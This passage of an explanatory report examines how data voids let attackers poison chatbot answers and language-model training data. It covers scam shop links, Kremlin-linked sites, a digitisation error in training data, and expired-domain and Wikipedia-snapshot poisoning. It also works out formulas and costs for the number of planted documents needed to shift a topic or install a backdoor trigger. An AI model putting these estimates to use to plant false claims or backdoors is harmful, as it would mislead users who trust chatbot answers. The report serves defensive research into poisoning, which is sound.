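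Answers about regional shops and international delivery were worse, with 16% including risky sites. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Such questions can be data voids even for a famous brand, because the company may have no shop in a given country and hardly anyone writes a page to say so.

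The chatbots occasionally made up regional sites for brands that had none, so Podqi's figures mix errors from retrieved pages with guesses that had nothing to do with planted pages. The figures also changed quickly. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. Podqi used prepared questions, so the results don't show how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money.

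A void can also open when a company disappears. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. According to findings from the scam-checking service Ask Silver, reported by Android Authority, shoppers kept looking for the old website, scammers set up lookalikes, and ChatGPT recommended some of them. This resembles the outdated terms in Golebiewski and boyd's list.

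### A meaningless phrase traced to training data

Cases that trace to training are much rarer. The clearest involves the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology investigated in 2025. The phrase seems to have started with two bacteriology papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers from Iran, probably through mistranslation, since the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

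The three researchers gave language models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the meaningless phrase. Two earlier models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. GPT-3 had no search tool, so it must have learned the phrase in training. They compared what was publicly known about each model's data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, because GPT-3's training data included text from it and the data for the two earlier models did not.

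There is a strong argument that the models learned the phrase in training, but a weaker one that they learned it from Common Crawl in particular. GPT-3 was also far larger than the two earlier models, so it may have been better at memorising rare text from any source. Its training data is private, so outsiders can't look for the passage. The test was also quite narrow. A model that completes a sentence from an old paper may have memorised that paper, and might not use the phrase when describing a microscope in its own words.

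Even so, the case shows that an error from very few documents can persist through several generations of models. Correct text about electron microscopes is plentiful, but very little of it contains the word "vegetative", so almost nothing competed with the erroneous phrase.

NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They think government control of the media has influenced the models. Training on text that a state dominates would produce this difference. But a chatbot that searches the web in Chinese would also read more of that text, so when search is available, the difference alone doesn't show whether it came from training or search.

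### Kremlin-linked sites and the dispute over volume

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) gives the view of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and stresses deliberate exploitation. In NewsGuard's July 2024 audit, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from one Russian operation 31.75% of the time. In March 2025, ten chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. The network consists of about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. One story claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. No such pilot existed, and searches for the name had previously led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant. In the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) instead attribute chatbots' references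 to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, not to "flooding the web with disinformation" (as quoted by Guerra and colleagues). In their audit, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a note that the source was unverified or disputed.

The 33% and 5% figures come from different questions and different sets of chatbots, so they aren't directly comparable, and the two sides disagree less than the figures suggest. Sadeghi also accepts that gaps in coverage matter. Nearly all the chatbots correctly described the massacre in Bucha, which the press had covered heavily, and the failures were concentrated where there was little coverage. She cites other tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

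The disagreement is about whether the number of planted articles matters once there is a gap. Sadeghi's best evidence that it does is from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. A claim on many sites is evidently harder to block than a claim on one, but that doesn't show that 10,000 articles are more persuasive than ten. The success of Guerra and colleagues' single pages suggests that retrieval, at least, doesn't require many articles. NewsGuard sells AI companies corrections of false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously.

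None of these figures shows that the Pravda network has affected training. The chatbots often cited its articles directly, which suggests they found them through search. But influencing training may be part of the aim. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that spreading Russian narratives "affects future AI".

A more recent test was fairly encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots, all with internet access, 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral. The other half assumed the story was true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. They left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the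 first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either the chatbots or the ordinary results, and those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

However, NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, and each had spread on both websites and social media, so they were not very deep voids. A false story that no fact-checker has noticed is a harder test, but such stories are hard to collect.

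Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only one source, written in Turkish, had debunked. He said a chatbot found that source and summarised it for him in English. Retrieval can therefore also counter a data void by finding the one accurate page that a person searching in English would miss.

In a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. NPR's results for one chatbot, Claude, fit this pattern, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers that failed to debunk a story. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. A published correction could therefore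 help both when a chatbot finds it by searching and when a developer later trains a model on it.

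## Cost estimates recalculated by topic

The number of documents an attacker must plant depends on what determines a model's answer: the planted text's share of the corpus, its share of the topic, or the number of planted documents. For the same corpus, estimates based on these assumptions can differ by a factor of 60,000. The assumptions also lead to very different estimates of how much accurate text a defender would have to publish.

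### Three formulas and the evidence for them

As before, *N* is the number of documents in the corpus, *c* the number of competing documents on the topic, and *p* the number of planted documents that reach the corpus.

- Fixed corpus share. If an attack needs a share *r* of the whole corpus, then *p* = *rN*, which grows in step with the corpus.
- Fixed topic share. If the planted text has to make up a share *t* of the text on its topic, then *p* / (*p* + *c*) = *t*, so *p* = *ct* / (1 − *t*). Only competing text matters.
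- Fixed number. The attack takes *k* documents, however large the corpus or the topic.

A fixed corpus share fits attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, because the planted text then competes with the whole corpus. Halder and colleagues studied this kind of damage using larger shares of corrupted text than backdoor researchers do.

They also mathematically analyzed a much simpler system, a kind of linear regression in which each training example concerns only one of many quantities. With *P* quantities, *D* examples and a planted share ε, each quantity gets on average (1 − ε)*D*/*P* clean examples and ε*D*/*P* planted ones. If clean examples are scarce, a single planted example can outweigh the clean ones for its quantity, and ε determines only how many quantities are affected this way. If clean examples are plentiful, every quantity gets some of both, and the planted influence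 is diluted in proportion to ε. This is close to a mathematical version of the data void argument, although a language model is far more complicated than a regression.

Topic share seems the best of the three measures for a false claim about a subject that other people write about. The evidence is indirect because it comes from image generators and from experiments, such as those by Churina and colleagues and by Krestnikov, that did not vary true and false text separately.

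Some retrieval research already measures poisoning by topic. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) added up to seven one-sided documents on each of 42 controversial topics to a collection of 51,898 documents. The additions made up at most about 0.6% of the collection, but the paper instead reports their average share of each topic's "ProCon" documents, which leaves out neutral Wikipedia pages. Counting relevant neutral pages would lower that share, so even a careful measurement depends on which documents count as competing text.

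A fixed number of documents is a suitable estimate for a backdoor whose trigger other text doesn't use, such as the one Souly and colleagues created with 250 documents. The number varies greatly with the behaviour, since Hu and colleagues' command-running agents barely responded to ten times as many. An attack on a real topic may need enough documents both for the model to learn the claim at all (*k*) and to outweigh the competing text (*ct* / (1 − *t*)). It would then need the larger of these two numbers.

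### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as Olmo 3's pretraining mix. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 15 billion documents. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Assumption | Planted documents needed | After unrelated text doubles the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the corpus | 15 million | 30 million |
| 90% of the topic, 40 competing documents | 360 | 360 |
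| 90% of the topic, 1 million competing documents | 9 million | 9 million |
| Fixed number, as for the gibberish trigger | 250 | 250 |

For the obscure topic, the corpus-share estimate is about 42,000 times the topic-share estimate. For the popular topic, the estimates are within a factor of two of each other, and the topic-share estimate is higher when there are more than about 1.7 million competing documents. A percentage of the corpus is therefore most misleading for the topics where an attack might be cheap.

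The last column assumes that none of the new text is about the topic. A developer who doubles a corpus by adding more web crawls will usually also collect more text about most topics. If *c* also doubles, the number of planted documents needed for a given topic share doubles too.

The 90% threshold is based loosely on Churina and colleagues, whose models mostly switched to the false answer only when at least 90% of the new statements were false. The estimate is very sensitive to this choice. Against 40 competing documents, a 50% threshold requires 40 planted documents and a 99% threshold requires 3,960. Shan and colleagues' attacks needed only about 2% as many planted pictures as clean ones. At that ratio, an attack would need 20,000 planted documents against a million competing ones but less than one against 40, so there must also be some minimum number.

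That minimum could make the estimate of 360 much too low. In Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, belief in a false claim usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If the minimum in pretraining were also 2,000, an attacker would need more than that only if there were more than about 220 competing documents. Nobody has measured the minimum for an obscure topic in pretraining, where a model may have little earlier knowledge to overcome.

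### From documents in the corpus to attempts

These estimates count only documents that reach the corpus. Dividing them by the inclusion probability gives the number of attempts. That probability often differs between kinds of text, so the ranking can change.

The next table uses results from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The middle column applies the paper's 0.13% estimate for comments on randomly chosen pages. The last column also applies the rewriting step some developers use, which kept 65.3% of brand claims but only 1.2% of gibberish triggers.

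| Goal | Attempts without rewriting | Attempts with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger, 250 documents | 192,000 | 16 million |
| False claim, 40 competing documents | 277,000 | 424,000 |
| False claim, 1 million competing documents | 6.9 billion | 10.6 billion |
| Claims making up 0.1% of the corpus | 11.5 billion | 17.7 billion |

The trigger takes fewer attempts than the claim about an obscure topic without rewriting, but almost 40 times as many with it. The large numbers suggest that comments could not succeed, since 6.9 billion is more than three times the number of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive.

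It also matters where an assessor counts the competing text. The 40 documents in the example are the ones left after filtering. If only 4% of pages get through, they began as 1,000 pages on the web. An attacker whose own pages get through equally often has to publish nine times as many, or 9,000. In general, if *s*ₚ and *s*꜀ are the inclusion probabilities of planted and competing pages, and *w* is the number of competing pages on the web, then

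- planted pages to publish = *w* × (*s*꜀ / *s*ₚ) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

A stricter filter that removes the same proportion of both kinds of page therefore makes it harder to reach a fixed number of documents, but not a given share of the topic.

### How much the assumptions matter

The trigger attack used fewer documents than the obscure claim would need, 250 compared with 360, but more tokens. The trigger documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, while 360 documents of 1,000 tokens contain only 360,000. If the effect depends on the number of tokens rather than documents, the obscure claim needs less text. In comments of about 50 tokens each, the obscure claim would take 7,200 comments that reach the corpus, and the trigger 8,400. Nobody knows whether thousands of short comments would have the same effect as a few hundred long documents.

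Deduplication can shrink a topic. If 30 of the 40 competing documents are copies of one press release, deduplication leaves 11, and a 90% share then requires 99 planted documents instead of 360.

Repetition could matter even more. The Olmo 3 team repeated its best pages up to seven times. If all 40 competing pages came from favoured sources and were repeated seven times, they would count as 280, and the attacker would need 2,520 planted pages, each used once. If the planted pages were repeated seven times instead and the competing pages used once, about 51 planted pages would be enough. These two figures differ by a factor of 49, assuming that training on one page seven times has the same effect as training on seven different pages.

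The formula also treats all documents as equally persuasive. In fine-tuning experiments by Li and colleagues, a model chose the more formal of two conflicting accounts roughly 60% of the time. If one formal page therefore counts as about 1.5 informal ones, the estimate of 360 planted documents rises to 540 when only the competing pages are formal and falls to 240 when only the planted pages are. This conversion is rough because the experiments measured how often the model preferred an account, not how strongly.

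Finally, some text on a topic may not compete with a false claim at all. Clarke and colleagues added clean examples that did not contradict the poisoned habit, and these strengthened it, but only when they were of the same kind as the poisoned examples. General instruction data did not strengthen it. Pages that mention a name without addressing the false claim should therefore probably not count towards *c*.

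### Published prices

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied ten datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures. Some of the websites' domain names had since expired, so anyone who bought them could change what later users downloaded. At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures, at 0.15 cents each.

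A buyer at that price gets pictures of whatever the expired sites happened to show. Carlini and colleagues also simulated a targeted attack, altering only their own copy of the data. For each of ten kinds of object, such as apples, they took 1,000 captions that named the object and replaced their pictures with a single unrelated one. A model trained on the altered data misidentified the unrelated picture in 60% of cases. They capped the cost of the domains at $1,000 for all ten attacks together, or at most 10 cents per picture replaced. Targeting a topic may therefore cost far more per picture but still little in total, because so few pictures need to be replaced.

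Each set of 1,000 pictures made up 0.00025% of the dataset. Its share of the topic was probably close to 100%, since the topic was a single picture that presumably had few or no other captions. So this early result, which people usually cite as a percentage of the dataset, may be another example of a data void attack.

By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the datasets came with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. When turned on, it protects users against replaced pictures but also discards many harmless ones that sites have only resized or compressed. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

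The $60 estimate does not cover ordinary web text, because Common Crawl saves a page's text when it visits. Someone who buys the domain later can influence future crawls but not the saved copy.

For text, Carlini and colleagues examined Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it permanently, even if volunteers remove the edit from the live site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could affect 6.5% of English articles this way. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they think blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these shares.

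For a single topic, the 6.5% is better read as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Someone who wants to change what a model learns about one village does not need to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, and the village's article may have few regular readers to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying each snapshot so that editors could remove bad edits first. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, but warned that attackers could turn to less active articles and languages with fewer moderators.

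Wikipedia's share of training data has also fallen. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. Altering 6.5% of its articles would now affect about 0.004% of that pool. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the documents could not reach that share even by rewriting all of Wikipedia. But a Wikipedia article on an obscure subject may still be one of the few pages about it.

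### Influence and reach

The low cost estimates are for empty topics, which hardly anyone asks about. Each planted page may have a large influence on the model's answer, but few people will see that answer.

Suppose people ask a chatbot *q* questions a year about a topic with *c* competing pages, and a 90% topic share is enough to change the answers. The attacker needs 9*c* documents, so each one affects *q* / (9*c*) questions a year. If people ask 100 questions a year about a supplement with 40 competing pages, the attacker affects about one question for every four planted documents. If they ask 50 million a year about a subject with a million competing pages, each planted document affects more than five questions. Each document therefore affects more questions on the popular subject, but few attackers could afford the nine million documents needed.

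A topic is thus more attractive as a target when people ask many questions about it relative to the amount of text available. Most obscure topics have little text but also draw few questions. The shorter 2025 version of *Data Void Exploits*, a paper on tracking and countering data voids, points out that a gap around a random string has no consequences, while one around a significant or emerging topic becomes a target.

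However, demand can change quickly. Golebiewski and boyd observed that most voids can be harmless until something makes many people search for the same term. Manipulators can create that demand themselves by promoting a new term. In the essay for Data & Society, boyd recalls that the manipulators were trying to send readers to a whole body of connected material rather than to one website.

Language models add a delay that could help an attacker. If someone obscure becomes famous after a model's training data ends, a model without web search has only the older text about that person, including anything an attacker planted. The attacker would have to guess correctly who would become famous, or plant text about many people in the hope that one of them would.

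Covering many topics takes a lot of documents. At 360 documents each, the 15 million documents in the corpus-share estimate would cover about 42,000 obscure topics. An attacker who wants to shift a model's politics in general, or damage its grammar, can't rely on a few obscure topics, so a percentage of the corpus is still a sensible starting point for estimating how many documents such an attack needs.

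### The cost of filling a void

The topic-share formula can also estimate how much reliable text would protect a topic. For each additional reliable page, the attacker must plant *t* / (1 − *t*) more pages, or nine when the threshold *t* is 90%. Increasing the number of reliable pages from 40 to 400 would therefore raise the number of planted pages needed from 360 to 3,600. At a 50% threshold, each reliable page offsets only one planted page, and at 10%, it takes nine reliable pages to offset one planted page.

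After an attack, the defender can rearrange the formula. To bring the planted share down to *t* when *p* planted documents are already in the corpus, the total number of competing documents has to be

- *c* = *p*(1 − *t*) / *t*

Against 360 planted documents, a defender would need 360 reliable ones to bring the planted share down to 50%, and 3,240 to bring it down to 10%. Writing the pages beforehand may be cheaper, but the defender has to guess which topics need them, and adding 360 pages to each of 10,000 obscure topics would take 3.6 million pages. Defenders have the advantage of being able to publish openly on established sites, which developers may favour. However, the added pages would not help if only the number of planted documents matters.

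Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, developed a way to track such contests in search results. They label each of the first 50 results as supporting one side, supporting the other or irrelevant, and score each side by the sum

- prominence = Σ 1 / rank

First place is worth 1 and tenth place 0.1. Mannino and colleagues applied this scoring to past Google results for Nellie Ohr, a little-known woman whom a conspiracy theory tied in 2017 to the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Pages promoting the theory filled the void first. Pages debunking it then rose, and the two groups alternated in the lead for about two years before the results settled. The debunking pages were most prominent when searches for her name peaked and mainstream newspapers covered the story. The researchers reconstructed the rankings with date-limited searches, which can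 be inaccurate when pages lack dates or have changed.

They then simulated the contest as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", using Wikipedia as a small stand-in for the web. They chose four pairs of opposing subjects, such as optimism and pessimism, and arbitrarily assigned one subject in each pair to each player. To create a void, they removed the pages that linked to only one of the two subjects. The players put these pages back one per turn, and a simulated search engine ranked them by relevance and how well linked they were.

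The mitigator could add pages at random, start with the best-linked ones (the "greedy" strategy), or balance a page's links against the cost of getting text onto it. In the first half of the game, the greedy strategy did best 95% of the time, compared with 3% for random order. The balanced strategy was less effective but cost less at first. The disinformer still finished ahead in three of the four contests.

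| Disinformer's side and mitigator's side | Pages available | Final prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative and procedural programming languages | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism and pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism and empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
| Classical and Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

In all four cases, the side with fewer pages won. But in the Ohr case, the debunking side finished ahead with 19 pages against 13. So the number of pages is a poor guide to who wins in search, where a few prominent pages can outrank many minor ones. Mannino and colleagues replayed the Ohr contest and found that adding the debunking pages in their actual order did about as well as adding them in random order, probably because nobody had coordinated them. They advise mitigators to work together, link to each other's pages and get influential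 sites involved.

That advice is only partly useful for training data. Links may help a crawler find a page, and prominent sites may do better in a developer's filters, but training has no first page of results. A mitigator who quickly publishes a few excellent pages could rank high in search results and still supply only a small share of the text a model learns from.
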